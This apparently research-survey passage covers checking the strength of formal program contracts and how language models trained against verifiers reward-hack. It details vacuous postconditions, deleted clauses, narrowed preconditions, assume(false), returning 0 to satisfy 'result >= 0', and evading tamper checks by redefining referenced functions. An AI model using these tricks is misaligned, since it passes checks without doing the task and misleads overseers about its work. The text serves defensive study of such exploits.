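VEB-Check gives no evidence that a contract allows several outputs, so Silva and colleagues classed a contract as "weak" whenever the check failed. This was right for 3,087 of 3,195 methods. The rule would be less accurate on a collection of mostly single-output contracts, because more of the failures would be single-output contracts that the tool could not prove to be so.

ProofPulse classified 805 contracts as strong, and 393 of them were multi-output. It had done much better in its own evaluation on programs from Dafny-Synthesis, where people had also labelled 184 of the 205 contracts it classified as strong, a precision of 90%. But people had labelled 84% of all the contracts in that test strong, so classifying every contract as strong would have been almost as precise. ProofPulse identified 13 of the 34 contracts that people had not labelled strong.

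ProofPulse does better with preconditions, which DafnyCert doesn't assess. It flags a precondition that neither the proof nor any caller in the program uses. In the same evaluation, its classification matched the human labels for all 63 preconditions that it counted as necessary and for 98 of the 104 that it flagged as unnecessary. For the maximum, it should flag the precondition that a and b differ, because the correct program also meets the exact postcondition when they are equal. DafnyCert certifies the same contract as strong without a warning.

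### Mutation scores as a fallback

When DafnyCert finds neither certificate, it uses a mutation score, the share of mutants that fail to verify. If any mutant verifies, DafnyCert labels the contract multi-output without proof. Mutation scores are a common measure of contract quality, and the certificates made it possible to test one against known answers. Of the 340 methods without an automatic certificate, 324 had a score.

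| True status | Every mutant killed | At least one survivor |
|---|---|---|
| Single-output (72) | 11 | 61 |
| Multi-output (252) | 21 | 231 |

Of the 72 single-output contracts, 61 had a score below 100%. No contract could have scored higher on these programs, because a single-output contract permits only programs that behave like the original, so every survivor was equivalent to it. A perfect score was no more reliable, since 21 of the 32 contracts that had one were multi-output. For those 21, none of the alterations produced a second program that verified. The correlation between the guesses and the truth was 0.10, hardly better than chance.

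A lower threshold works better. If DafnyCert had predicted "multi-output" only for scores under 83%, the correlation would have been 0.70. But Silva and colleagues found that threshold by looking at the answers, so it may not suit another collection. The right threshold depends on how many equivalent mutants the programs yield, which nobody knows in advance.

The 324 methods are also an unfavourable sample, because both kinds of certificate had failed on them. This excluded multi-output contracts with obvious gaps and single-output contracts with easy proofs. The result therefore doesn't show how well mutation scores work on all contracts, but it does show that a score between 0 and 100% can't be read directly as a measure of how much behaviour a contract leaves open. The 82% average that Amaral and colleagues found for their 794 programs could reflect many gaps or many equivalent mutants.

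### One wrong answer and several right ones

As the tournament task showed, a contract that allows only one output can still describe the wrong function, so some information about the task has to come from elsewhere, such as a few recorded answers. The system in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) tests each contract on inputs with a known intended output. It first checks that the precondition permits the input and the postcondition accepts the intended output. On the list (0, 1), this check would expose the smaller-element contract, which rejects the intended output, 1. The system then searches for another output that the postcondition accepts, beginning with outputs similar to the intended one because they are often accepted too. Unlike a proof, the search can miss such an output, and it covers only the recorded inputs. If a certificate shows that a contract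 allows only one output, checking a recorded answer is enough to determine whether the contract requires that answer on that input, and no search is necessary.

This assumes that the intended output is unique, and the paper limits its search to tasks where it is. But the binary search and shared-elements tasks have several right answers, so VeriEquivBench would not give the equivalence score to a perfect contract for either task, and DafnyCert would label it weak. A model trained on these verdicts would learn to specify the order of a list even when the user had left it open.

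The second program in a DafnyCert certificate helps with such cases because it gives a person two results to compare. If the original returns [4, 5], the freedom may be deliberate when the mutant returns [5, 4], but not when it returns an empty list. However, one certificate shows only one kind of freedom, and a contract may allow both a harmless kind and a harmful one. For example, the contract of a Dafny-Synthesis method that lists the even numbers in an array doesn't specify their order, which Zeng and colleagues reported as its defect. It also doesn't specify how often each number appears, so for the array [2, 4] it accepts both [4, 2] and [2, 2, 4]. A person who saw [4, 2] and approved it might never learn that the contract also accepts [2, 2, 4].

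A tester could handle some of these tasks by changing what the strength certificate proves. For the even numbers, the last postcondition of the generated method could require the two results to contain the same numbers equally often, instead of being equal. A contract that leaves only the order open would then pass, and the one in Dafny-Synthesis would fail. The tester would have to specify for each task which differences between outputs don't matter, and a mistake there would let a weak contract through.

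## Models that write contracts and weaken them to pass

Language models often write a contract for an existing program, and a verifier then checks whether the program meets it. If passing verification is the only goal, the model does better by writing a weaker contract, because a program that meets a contract also meets any weaker version, and the weaker version is usually easier to prove. A weak contract on a helper method can make a caller's proof fail, but the outermost method has no caller, so weakening its contract cannot break another proof.

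### The incentive in numbers

Reinforcement learning can turn this advantage into a habit. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer only with the others in its group. For an answer with reward r, it computes an "advantage":

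advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight contracts for a difficult program and gets a reward of 1 for each that verifies and 0 for each that doesn't. Seven are serious attempts whose proofs fail, and the eighth has the postcondition `true`. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is √(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.33. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the vacuous contract an advantage of about +2.65 and each serious attempt about −0.38. Training moves the model towards the vacuous contract and away from all seven serious attempts, even if one of them was exactly right and lacked only a step in its proof.

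Partial credit for code that compiles doesn't help. If the seven failures each get 0.2 and the vacuous contract gets 0.5, the advantages are still −0.38 and +2.65, because the formula cancels any change of scale. If all eight contracts become vacuous, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the reward no longer changes the model.

### Three ways to ask for less

The simplest way for a model to pass is to write a postcondition with no content. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models to write Dafny contracts and found postconditions such as `-1.111 == -1.111` and `"abc" == "abc"`. A postcondition that repeats the precondition is just as empty, and the paper had to adjust one of its measures to exclude it.

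A model can also drop or loosen the clauses that are hard to prove. One program in *Re:Form* searches a square grid for the letter "p" and returns its position. The reference contract requires that the returned cell contain a "p". A model rewarded only for passing verification instead required each coordinate to be at least −1 and less than the width of the grid. A program that always returns (0, 0) meets this contract. The weak contract is harder to spot than `"abc" == "abc"` because it looks like a real statement about the result. In training, this happens across many samples, because contracts with the difficult clause fail and those without it pass. An agent that can run the verifier could do the same in one session by deleting clauses until the proof succeeds.

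The remaining option is to narrow the precondition. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A contract that requires a non-empty array verifies without specifying the result for an empty one. The postcondition may look complete to a reader who doesn't know that the method handles empty arrays.

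The documented cases come from research experiments like these. There seems to be no first-hand account from 2025 or 2026 of a coding agent loosening a contract in a working Dafny, Verus or Lean project. The Spec-Harness tests of Claude Code and Codex found verified contracts that were weak or too narrow, but the finished contracts don't show whether the agents started with stricter ones.

### Training with the verifier alone

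Yan and colleagues measured the effect by training the same models with different rewards. They taught Qwen2.5 models basic Dafny from a few thousand examples, then used reinforcement learning on another 4,500 programs. One reward gave credit only for compiling and verifying. Another added credit if the contract was at least as strong as a reference contract. Dafny checked this with two of the implications that VERINA uses. The model's precondition had to permit every input that the reference permits, and on those inputs its postcondition had to rule out every output that the reference rules out. The table gives results on 512 unseen programs. The last column is the third divided by the second.

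| Model and training | Verified | Verified and at least as strong as the reference | Strong share of verified contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 27.9% | 52% |
| 7B, verifier only | 89.1% | 30.7% | 34% |
| 7B, verifier and reference | 78.1% | 49.8% | 64% |
| 14B, before reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| 14B, verifier only | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
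| 14B, verifier and reference | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

Training the 7B model with the verifier alone raised the share of verified contracts by 36 percentage points but the share of strong ones by only three. Adding the reference check lowered the verified share by 11 points and raised the strong share by 19. For a 3B model, Yan and colleagues report that the share of strong contracts kept falling during verifier-only training. Its reported result, 30.7%, is still above the 26.6% it started with, so the verifier-only reward mostly added weak contracts rather than reducing the share of strong ones.

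Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, revising each program up to ten times until Dafny accepted it, so this process created the same incentive to write weaker contracts.

One of the paper's examples also needs correcting. Yan and colleagues say that the model trained with the reference check wrote a contract for the grid program that is strictly stronger than the reference, because it also covers grids without a "p". One of the contract's clauses applies when both coordinates are −1 and the other when neither is, so neither clause rules out the result (−1, 3). The reference forbids that result when the grid contains a "p". As printed, the contract should therefore fail the second check, and the example may be missing a clause.

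### Filtering weak contracts out of the examples

The problem can arise without any change to the model's weights. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Verus. Each verified translation could then appear as an example in later prompts, so later translations could copy a trick that had passed verification once.

To see how much their safeguards mattered, the researchers removed them and ran the system on 100 programs. The model used `assume(false)` first in one translation and soon in all of them. This debugging statement makes the verifier accept any program. When the researchers blocked it, the model used trivial contracts, translations with small gaps in the contract, and a little-used setting that allows infinite loops.

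AlphaVerus has three safeguards. A text search looks for known tricks, including `assume(false)` and trivial preconditions. A language model compares each translation with the Dafny original, which can reveal a missing clause. An "exploit model" then generates 32 simple programs intended to meet the translated contract without doing the task, such as one that always returns an empty array. If Verus verifies any of them, AlphaVerus discards the translation.

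The exploit model would also work where there is no original contract to compare with. But it can miss a gap that only a more complicated program would exploit. It is also a poor test for a narrowed precondition, because a trivial program still has to give acceptable results on the remaining inputs. Only comparison with the original is likely to catch the narrowing.

The system produced 247 translations from 562 Dafny programs, along with 579 examples of programs that exploit a contract. Aggarwal and colleagues counted a translation as faithful if it passed all three safeguards, so the 247 include any weak contract that the safeguards missed.

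### SpecRL's graded reward

AlphaVerus either keeps a contract or discards it. SpecRL instead rewards a model for each wrong output that its contract rejects. For every training program, a language model proposes inputs, and the program runs on them to produce the right outputs. The language model then proposes wrong outputs that a weak contract might accept. There are about 12 of these tests per program, and the reward has four parts:

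- 0.05 if the answer contains Dafny code in a usable form
- 0.15 if the code compiles
- 0.30 if it verifies
- 0.50 times the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects, but only if it verifies

For the array maximum, three tests use the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with the wrong outputs 14, 100 and 3. The fourth uses an empty array with the wrong output 99.

| Contract | Wrong outputs rejected | Total reward |
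|---|---|---|
| Array must not be empty; m is at least as large as every element | 1 of 4 | 0.625 |
| No precondition; m is at least as large as every element and, unless the array is empty, is one of them | 3 of 4 | 0.875 |
| Same, and m is −1 if the array is empty | 4 of 4 | 1.000 |

Testing the empty array exposes the narrowed precondition in the first row, because the contract excludes that input and so permits any output for it, including 99. If some test uses an excluded input, narrowing the precondition therefore lowers the score, just as loosening the postcondition does.

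A yes-or-no comparison with a reference contract stops giving useful feedback once the model's contract passes. In one SpecRL example, a method searches a list for an item with a given name. The reference contract requires only that the item be in the list if the method returns true. It permits a method that always returns false, and it rejects two of eight wrong outputs. A model trained with the yes-or-no reward added that the result must be true if the first item matches. This contract is stronger than the reference, so it gets full reward, but it rejects only five of the eight wrong outputs. A contract that covers every position rejects all eight. The yes-or-no reward is the same for both of these contracts, while the graded reward rises from 0.81 for the first to 1 for the second.

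### Zero reward for vacuous contracts

Grading alone doesn't remove the incentive to write a vacuous contract. `ensures true` rejects no wrong outputs but earns 0.50 because it verifies, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification earns 0.20. SpecRL therefore gives a total of zero to any answer with a vacuous annotation such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. It also gives zero to answers that change the program or contain an `assume` statement, since these avoid the proof.

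To see the effect, take a group of eight answers. One is vacuous and verifies. Another also verifies and rejects six of ten wrong outputs. The other six compile but fail verification. Their advantages depend on the reward:

| Reward | Vacuous contract | Informative contract | Each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling and verifying only | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Graded reward | +0.90 | +2.33 | −0.54 |
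| Graded reward, zero for vacuous contracts | −1.15 | +2.52 | −0.23 |

Training still favours the vacuous contract over the failed attempts unless the zero rule is applied, which puts the vacuous contract last. In the earlier group of one vacuous contract and seven serious but failed attempts, the rule reverses the signs, so the vacuous contract gets −2.65 and each failed attempt gets +0.38.

The rule works only if the system recognises the contract as vacuous. A search for the text `ensures true` would miss `-1.111 == -1.111`. A contract can also be very weak without being vacuous. "The result is at least 0" earns at least 0.50 if it verifies, and if the other seven attempts all compile and fail, it gets the full +2.65, however few wrong outputs it rejects. The graded part of the reward matters only when the group contains another verified contract. Such groups were probably common in SpecRL's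 training, because it began with the models that Yan and colleagues had taught Dafny, and their 7B model already verified about half of similar programs.

### Results and ablations

Huang and colleagues tested the trained models on 232 longer programs, each with several methods. The yes-or-no reward in the table uses *Re:Form*'s comparison with a reference. The figures are averages for a single attempt, and the first two in the "verified" column are calculated from the relative gains in the paper.

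| Model | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before reinforcement learning | 5.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| 7B, yes-or-no reward | 7.8% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| 7B, SpecRL | 10.4% | 24.3% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.1% | 19.6% | Not reported |

SpecRL's lead in rejecting wrong outputs is unsurprising, because it trained on tests of the same kind. The last column is better evidence, because SpecRL's result is almost twice that of the model trained with the yes-or-no reward, which targets exactly that measure. This is possibly because the yes-or-no reward gives no credit for a contract that improves but still falls short of the reference.

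Nine in ten of SpecRL's attempts on these programs still fail verification. Its average rejection rate of 24.3% is higher than the share that pass, so the average can't include failed contracts as zeros. It therefore doesn't show how often the model produces a contract that is both proved and strong.

SpecRL also raised the verification rate. Huang and colleagues think this is because stronger contracts on helper methods give callers the facts they need. Their explanation fits the results on longer programs, where the 7B model's verification rate nearly doubled. On 107 mostly shorter programs from DafnyBench, it rose only from 22.4% to 26.4%.

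They also retrained a 1.5B model with parts of the reward missing. With the full reward, the model's contracts rejected 22.2% of wrong outputs, and 4.4% of attempts verified. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the rejection rate fell to 19.1%, still slightly above the 17.8% before reinforcement learning. Without the verification requirement, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but the share of attempts that verified fell below the model's initial 1.7%. The postcondition `false` rejects every wrong output, so a model that doesn't have to prove its contract is rewarded for making it too strict rather than too weak.

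No ablation removed the zero rule, so its contribution is unknown. The method assumes that the program's output is the only right one for each input. If the program has a bug, SpecRL rewards a contract that describes the bug. It also penalises a contract deliberately written to allow more than one output.

### Reviewing strength after verification

A system can also look for weak contracts without any training. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four agents to plan the contracts for a C program, write them, repair them after failed proofs and review their strength. The agents can edit only the contracts and other annotations, so they can't change the program to fit the contracts.

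Once the contracts verify, a language model reviews them for incomplete postconditions, narrow preconditions and trivial contracts. It can accept the result, send it back for improvement, or restart the planning if the weakness affects several functions. It can also run a two-call test like DafnyCert's certificate for a single output, and if the proof fails, it receives any counterexample. The test doesn't help with narrowed preconditions, so the review relies on the model's judgement for those.

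Ma and colleagues used the 50 C files from the SpecSyn study to measure how much each stage contributes. Precision again measures correctness, and recall measures coverage of the reference clauses.

| Stages in use | Precision, DeepSeek-V4 | Recall, DeepSeek-V4 | Precision, GPT-5 | Recall, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and writing | 90.2% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 71.5% |
| Planning, writing and repair | 94.8% | 82.1% | 94.3% | 76.2% |
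| All four | 96.8% | 89.0% | 96.1% | 82.8% |

With DeepSeek-V4, repair made more clauses correct, but the clauses covered less of the reference. This would be expected if some repairs deleted or loosened clauses to get a proof. The table is only weak evidence that they did, because recall rose with GPT-5 and adding a stage changes everything the agents do afterwards. The review had a clearer benefit, since it raised recall by six to seven percentage points with both models, and precision rose too.

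For comparison, the coding agent Codex had 96.1% precision and 82.4% recall with GPT-5.6. However, SpecAgent's reviewer examines only contracts that pass verification, and only 60% to 64% of runs had passed after ten agent calls, the most the system allows.

### When loosening is the right repair

A proof can also fail because the contract is too strong, and then someone has to weaken it. *SpecGen* (2024) describes a tool based partly on this idea. The tool first shows a language model the verifier's error messages and asks for a better contract. If several rounds fail, it applies four kinds of mutation to the failed clauses and picks the variants that seem most likely to pass.

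This works well when the model has made a small mistake. Suppose a contract for the maximum m of a and b has two clauses, "m is one of the elements" and `m > a && m > b`. No output can satisfy both, because m would have to be larger than itself. The model should have written `>=` instead of `>`. We can count what each repair permits using the same small example as before, where a, b and m are each 0, 1 or 2.

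| Repair | Does a correct program verify? | Right pairs accepted (of 9) | Wrong pairs accepted (of 18) | Programs that meet it (of 19,683) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change both `>` to `>=` | Yes | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Change both `>` to `>=`, and "and" to "or" | Yes | 9 | 6 | 64 |
| Delete the clause | Yes | 9 | 6 | 64 |
| Add a precondition that is never true | Yes | 9 | 18 | 19,683 |

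All four repairs loosen the contract, and the verifier accepts them all. Only the first is right, because it admits exactly the correct outputs. The second and third permit a program that always returns `a`. A tool that selects variants only by how likely they are to pass does not favor the right one. This may partly explain why the Path2Spec study found that many of SpecGen's verified contracts were vacuous, although the language model could also have written them that way before any mutation.

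To tell a legitimate repair from an illegitimate one, we need to know why the proof failed.

| Cause of the failed proof | Evidence for it | Right repair |
|---|---|---|
| The contract is too strict | It rejects an output known to be right | Loosen it just enough to accept that output |
| The program has a bug | The contract rejects the program's output, and that output is known to be wrong | Fix the program |
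| A helper method's contract is too weak | The helper's code does what its caller needs, but its contract doesn't promise it | Strengthen the helper's contract |
| The prover missed a proof | Tests find no output of the program that the contract rejects | Add steps to the proof |

Only the first cause justifies loosening the contract. The third calls for a stronger contract, and SpecAgent was designed partly for this case. Its repair agent can go back and strengthen a contract that had already passed verification, whereas earlier tools kept changing the clause where the proof failed.

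A verifier cannot distinguish the first two causes, because in both the contract rejects what the program returns. Only information about the intended behaviour shows whether the contract or the program is wrong. If people already trust the program, as SpecGen and SpecRL assume, running it provides that information. If they don't, the right output has to come from another source, such as a worked example from the user.

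Yan and colleagues tested their model on six small programs with typical Python bugs, including faulty versions of the absolute value and maximum functions. Dafny rejected three of the programs because it couldn't prove the intended condition. An agent told to make the proof pass could have weakened those contracts and hidden the bugs.

If a contract rejects an output known to be right, it needs loosening, but that doesn't show that a particular edit is safe. To check an edit, a tester can look for wrong outputs that the new contract permits and the old one didn't. In the maximum example, changing "and" to "or" permits the wrong output 0 for the inputs 0 and 2. Tests with corrupted outputs can find such cases. When the program verifies against several repaired contracts, a tool can keep the strongest, as IronSpec does with altered contracts. In this example it would choose the correct `>=`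 version, because that version implies the other two postconditions. If the program is wrong, though, the strongest contract that verifies may describe the bug.

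## Training a model against contracts that are already weak

A model that writes its own contracts can earn reward by weakening them, which is why Huang and colleagues gave zero reward for trivial ones. Freezing the contract removes that option, but it doesn't help if the contract was weak from the start. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model on tasks with fixed contracts. The model wrote only the program, and it earned nothing if it changed the contract. Its reward rose quickly, but some programs that earned full reward did not do the task.

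### A fixed contract and a staged reward

The tasks came from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tan co-authored. The benchmark was built to test whether language models can write a program and its proof for a given contract, and it has 12,504 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. For this experiment Tan used the Dafny tasks derived from APPS, a set of Python programming problems with English descriptions and test cases. APPS has no contracts, so a language model wrote them, and a language model also acted as judge.

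Each prompt contained the English description, the contract and a method with an empty body. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 tasks and kept another 265 for validation. The model wrote eight programs per training task, and training favoured those that scored above their group's average. The reward had three levels:

- 1 if the program builds and verifies with the contract unchanged
- 0.1 if it builds with the contract unchanged but doesn't verify
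- 0 otherwise

A script detected changed contracts by comparing the text of the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals, ignoring spacing. It also gave zero to programs that used `assume false` or switched off verification.

Comparing only the clauses can miss a change in what a contract means, because a clause can call a function defined elsewhere in the file. If a postcondition says `result == F(x)`, a model could leave that line alone and redefine `F`. Tan reports no case of this. Bursuc and colleagues prevent it by having the model return only the code for marked slots, which a script inserts into the original file. They also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one slot and close it in a later one, commenting out the contract between them, but no model did. The benchmark rules in *AxDafny* (2026) forbid changes to definitions as well as contracts.

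### The reward curve

Tan measured validation reward with one program per task. The reward is v + 0.1b, where v is the share of programs that verify and b is the share that only build, so it can be higher than the success rate, v. Since v + b is at most 1, v must be at least (reward − 0.1) / 0.9. The last column gives this lower bound.

| Checkpoint | Training reward | Validation reward | Validation programs that verified |
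|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not reported | 0.022 | 0% to 2.2% |
| Best validation result (step 430) | 0.595 | 0.581 | 53.4% to 58.1% |
| End of training (step 500) | 0.752 | 0.539 | 48.8% to 53.9% |

Partial credit accounts for less than 0.05 of the best result, so most of the rise came from programs that verified. The final level is surprisingly high for a small model. In the Vericoding tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 40.8% of the APPS tasks in Dafny with up to five attempts per task, although the two sets of tasks are not identical.

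After step 430 the training reward kept rising while the validation reward fell, a common sign that a model is overfitting to its training tasks. By the end, the model had gone through those tasks about 13 times. Overfitting is a separate problem from weak contracts. The validation tasks came from the same source as the training tasks, so exploiting weak contracts would raise both rewards, and Tan found that the model was doing this only by reading its programs.

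### Returning zero for every input

The training software logged the model's programs for five validation tasks at every checkpoint. Most of the verified programs were short, and over training the model settled on nearly the same text for each task. In one task, Cowbell Packing, the program receives two whole numbers and a list and must return one number. The contract's only postcondition was `result >= 0`.

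The model's whole program was `result := 0;`. Dafny correctly verified it, and would also verify a program that always returned 7. The prompt described the real task in English, but the reward didn't depend on that description.

Training of this kind is especially good at finding weak contracts. A group of eight programs is informative only if their rewards differ. If each program verifies with probability p, and we ignore the credit for building, Tan gives the chance of a mixed group as

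1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

Suppose the model satisfies a weak contract in 20% of its attempts and a sound contract for a hard task in 1%. The chance of a mixed group is 83% for the weak contract and 8% for the sound one. The weak contract therefore affects training about ten times as often, while the model can barely write Dafny.

Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that changed the contract or used a forbidden construct. The cowbell program did neither, so it counts as a strict success. A check for tampering can't detect a contract that was already weak when the model received it.

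### A contract that contains the answer

Another logged task asked for the remaining area of a farm, given its dimensions a and b. The prompt included the function `RemainingFarmArea`, which computes `a * b - a - b + 1`. One postcondition required the result to equal the function's value, and the other required it to be non-negative.

The model wrote `result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);`, which verifies. This contract isn't weak, because it permits exactly one output for each input, although Tan calls both cases "specification hacking". The program is correct if the formula is. DafnyCert should certify the contract as single-output, and tests with corrupted outputs would find no gap.

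The contract leaks the solution, so a model can copy the program from it. The copied program still computes the area of a farm correctly, whereas the cowbell program is useless. But the task no longer tests whether a model can work out the answer, and rewarding the copy teaches the model little about programming.

Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent leaks with ghost functions, which exist only for proofs and which compiled code can't call. If `RemainingFarmArea` were a ghost function, the model's program would fail, but the model could still copy the formula and write `result := a * b - a - b + 1;`. A ghost function helps more when its definition doesn't show how to solve the task. One task in the benchmark is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of bits. A ghost function converts a list of bits to a number, and the postcondition requires the result's value to equal the sum of the inputs'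 values, so the model still has to work out how to produce the bits.

Thakur and colleagues tried to prevent leaks in CLEVER by writing contracts as logical statements that can't run as code. Their example is the task about palindromes whose sum is at most w. One version of the contract is a Boolean expression, which a model can copy as its program and prove correct by unfolding definitions. The recommended version, which is the reference contract discussed earlier, uses implications instead. Rewriting the contract this way to avoid a leak made it so weak that a program can satisfy it by always returning false.

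*WybeCoder* (2026) points out that CLEVER's remedy is also incomplete. The benchmark defines the Fibonacci numbers by a relation that lists the first terms and the rule for the next one, so a model can easily recover the recursive program. Bursuc and colleagues show GPT-5 doing this for a variant in which each term is the sum of the previous four. Its program keeps the last four terms and applies the rule, though GPT-5 still needed a proof by induction to connect the program to the relation. *WybeCoder* accepts contracts that reveal an implementation but requires an imperative program, a sequence of commands that update variables, so that a model can't just copy a function from the contract.

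### How common the faults were

Five tasks out of 265 don't establish an overall rate for either fault, and Tan doesn't claim one. Dafny programs can be compiled and run, so the rate of weak contracts could have been estimated by running every verified program on its task's APPS test cases and counting the failures. This would not reveal leaked solutions, because those programs return the right answers.

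Bursuc and colleagues checked the benchmark by reading five randomly chosen solved tasks for each combination of language and source, about 120 in all. Roughly 9% of the contracts were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations, for instance from Dafny into Verus. Only five of the tasks were Dafny tasks from APPS, so the sample provides little evidence about Tan's training set. Weak contracts are easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among solved tasks than among all tasks. The rate among solved tasks matters more for training, because only solved tasks earn full reward.

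The benchmark also has a quality score, which penalises placeholder values, near-duplicates and similar faults, but not weak contracts with postconditions like `result >= 0`. The Dafny tasks from APPS scored 97.7 out of 100, the highest of any Dafny source.

Tan may also have trained on tasks that the benchmark's own checks had rejected. The 618 training and 265 validation tasks add up to 883, the number of Dafny tasks from APPS before checks on compilation, formatting and quality removed 206 and left 677. Tan doesn't explain why the first experiment used more than 677 tasks, but the matching totals suggest that it included the 206 rejected ones.

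Models also exploit weak contracts without any special training. In one Lean task, which came from CLEVER, the program should sort a list and remove repeated elements. The contract requires a sorted result in which, for every x,

x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result.

One contract required that x be in the result if and only if x occurs in the result exactly once. A model satisfied it by returning the empty list for every input, because both sides of the condition are then false for every x. For the input [5, 3, 5], the contract accepts [], [3], [5] and [3, 5]. It should have required every element of the input to be in the result and, separately, that no element occur twice.

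Bursuc and colleagues consider tasks with weak contracts valid, though different from those originally intended. This is reasonable for testing whether models can satisfy a given contract, since the models they tested did not receive the English descriptions. But weak contracts can inflate scores. They report one group of 4,006 Lean tasks separately because its contracts are weaker, and GPT-5 solved 38.0% of these tasks, compared with 17.9% of the other Lean tasks.

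### Filtering the training tasks

Tan responded by filtering the tasks and training again. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each of the benchmark's 2,334 Dafny tasks from 0 to 3 on difficulty, on how faithfully the contract matched the description, and on how much of the solution it leaked. Tan kept 1,149 tasks with faithful contracts, little leakage and some difficulty, and used 919 for training and 230 for testing.

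| Source | Tasks before filtering | Tasks after filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 677 | 196 | 29% |
| DafnyBench | 443 | 294 | 66% |
| NumPy documentation | 661 | 335 | 51% |
| Four other sources | 553 | 324 | 59% |

The filter removed 71% of the APPS tasks but only 42% of the rest, which suggests that the first experiment used an unusually poor source. The filter also removed tasks that were just easy, so 71% isn't the rate of faulty contracts. Tan doesn't report checking the scores against human judgement, so some weak contracts may remain.

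On the filtered tasks, a new run started with a validation reward of 0.003, reached 0.247 at step 120 and ended at 0.097 at step 150. The drop from the first run's 0.581 is what one would expect if much of the earlier reward came from weak or leaking contracts. But several other things changed too:

- The filter removed easy tasks even when their contracts were good.
- APPS supplied all the tasks in the first run but only 17% of the training tasks in the second.
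- The model had to return its code in a structured format (JSON), which can cause failures unrelated to Dafny. In a later experiment with the same format, about 70% of a larger model's answers were initially unreadable.

The experiment therefore can't show how much of the drop came from better contracts. A fairer comparison would have been to run the first trained model, using its original format, on the filtered APPS tasks it hadn't trained on.

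Better contracts don't explain the fall from 0.247 to 0.097 either. The training reward fell from 0.197 to 0.090 over the same steps, so the model got worse even on its training tasks. Tan suggests that filtering made the reward more faithful but successes rarer, which leaves fewer mixed groups to learn from. That could explain slow progress, but not why the model lost ability it had gained.

### Several attempts with error messages

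Another experiment used the filtered tasks but allowed the model up to four attempts, showing it Dafny's error messages after each failure. Verifying on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each later attempt reduced the reward by a quarter. The model now lost half a point for changing the contract or bypassing verification, instead of earning zero.

The thesis's abstract describes the result as a rise in the "verified pass rate" from 9.7% to 31.1%, but these figures measure different things. The 9.7% is the final staged reward of the 7B model in the previous run. If the reward levels were the same as before, a model could earn 0.097 by building 97% of its programs without verifying any of them. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that a different, 30B model solved within four attempts after training. That model solved 5.4% before training, so the rise from 5.4% to 31.1% better measures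 the effect of training.

Little of the improvement came from repairing failed programs. Of 320 logged validation runs, 90 ended in a verified program, 87 of them on the first attempt. Tan didn't repeat the inspection for weak contracts, so it is unknown how many of these programs did the intended task.

### Checking contracts before training

IronSpec's sanity checker, which takes much less compute than a language model's judgement, would have caught the cowbell contract. It would give its serious warning because the postcondition `result >= 0` never mentions the input. The checks in *AxDafny* looked for missing and trivially true postconditions, and `result >= 0` is neither. *AxDafny* also used a language model to compare its 250 contracts with the original problems. The model flagged 14 as mismatches, and people revised and reviewed these before release.

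*VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of 1,006 competitive-programming problems, checked its postconditions with automatic tests and expert review. The tool Post2Exe converted 854 of them into a testable form and found 60 incomplete. Two reviewers read the other 152 and found 13 more. They initially disagreed on 21, ten of which turned out to be incomplete, so a single reader could easily have missed some. Including those with other faults, 132 contracts (13.1%) needed correction.

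The programs generated during training can also help identify weak contracts. If two of the eight programs in a group verify but return different results on the same permitted input, they prove that the contract allows several outputs, as DafnyCert's certificates do. Someone would still have to decide whether the task has several right answers. The comparison reveals nothing once every program returns 0, so it would work best early in training, while the programs still vary. It also can't detect a postcondition that leaks the solution, as in the farm task, where every verified program returns the same number. A script could instead flag programs that call a function named in the postcondition, but it would miss programs that copy the formula.
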